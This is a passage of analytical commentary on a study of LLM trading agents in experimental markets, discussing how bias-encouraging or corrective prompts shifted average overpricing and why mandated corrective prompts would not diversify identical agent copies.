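These numbers are probably average prices for the share worth 14. Ouyang and Sui describe them as the strength of each kind of reasoning, but they scored reasoning from 0 to 1. If so, encouraging momentum trading raised the average overpricing from about 3 to 8.3, and discouraging it cut the overpricing to 1.4.

All twenty discouraging prompts lowered the average, nine of them by a statistically significant amount. One of the nine discouraged the belief that this time is different, even though that belief was no more common in agents' notes when the share was overpriced. The reminder about fundamental value may therefore have caused most of the reduction. A prompt containing only that reminder would be a useful comparison.

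The average price was closest to 14 when the prompt encouraged a bias, the fear of losses. Agents with this bias are probably reluctant to buy at high prices, which would offset the general tendency to overpay. The same prompt might increase the pricing error in a market where the share was already priced too low. Prices can also swing widely in both directions and still average close to 14.

Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require corrective instructions in the prompts of commercial trading agents. This could reduce bubbles, but it would not diversify the market. In the example of the 1,000 trend-followers, a corrective prompt would make each copy buy fewer than 10 shares, but all the copies would still follow the same rule, and none would become a seller to offset the buyers.

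That is fine if the rule is right. Here it was easy to get right because the instructions stated that the share was worth exactly 14, but nobody can give a trading agent the exact value of a real company. If a required prompt led every copy to value a company 20% too high, they would all be willing to overpay, and none would have a reason to sell until the price had risen at least that far. Ross and colleagues' false market comments did similar damage in the other direction.
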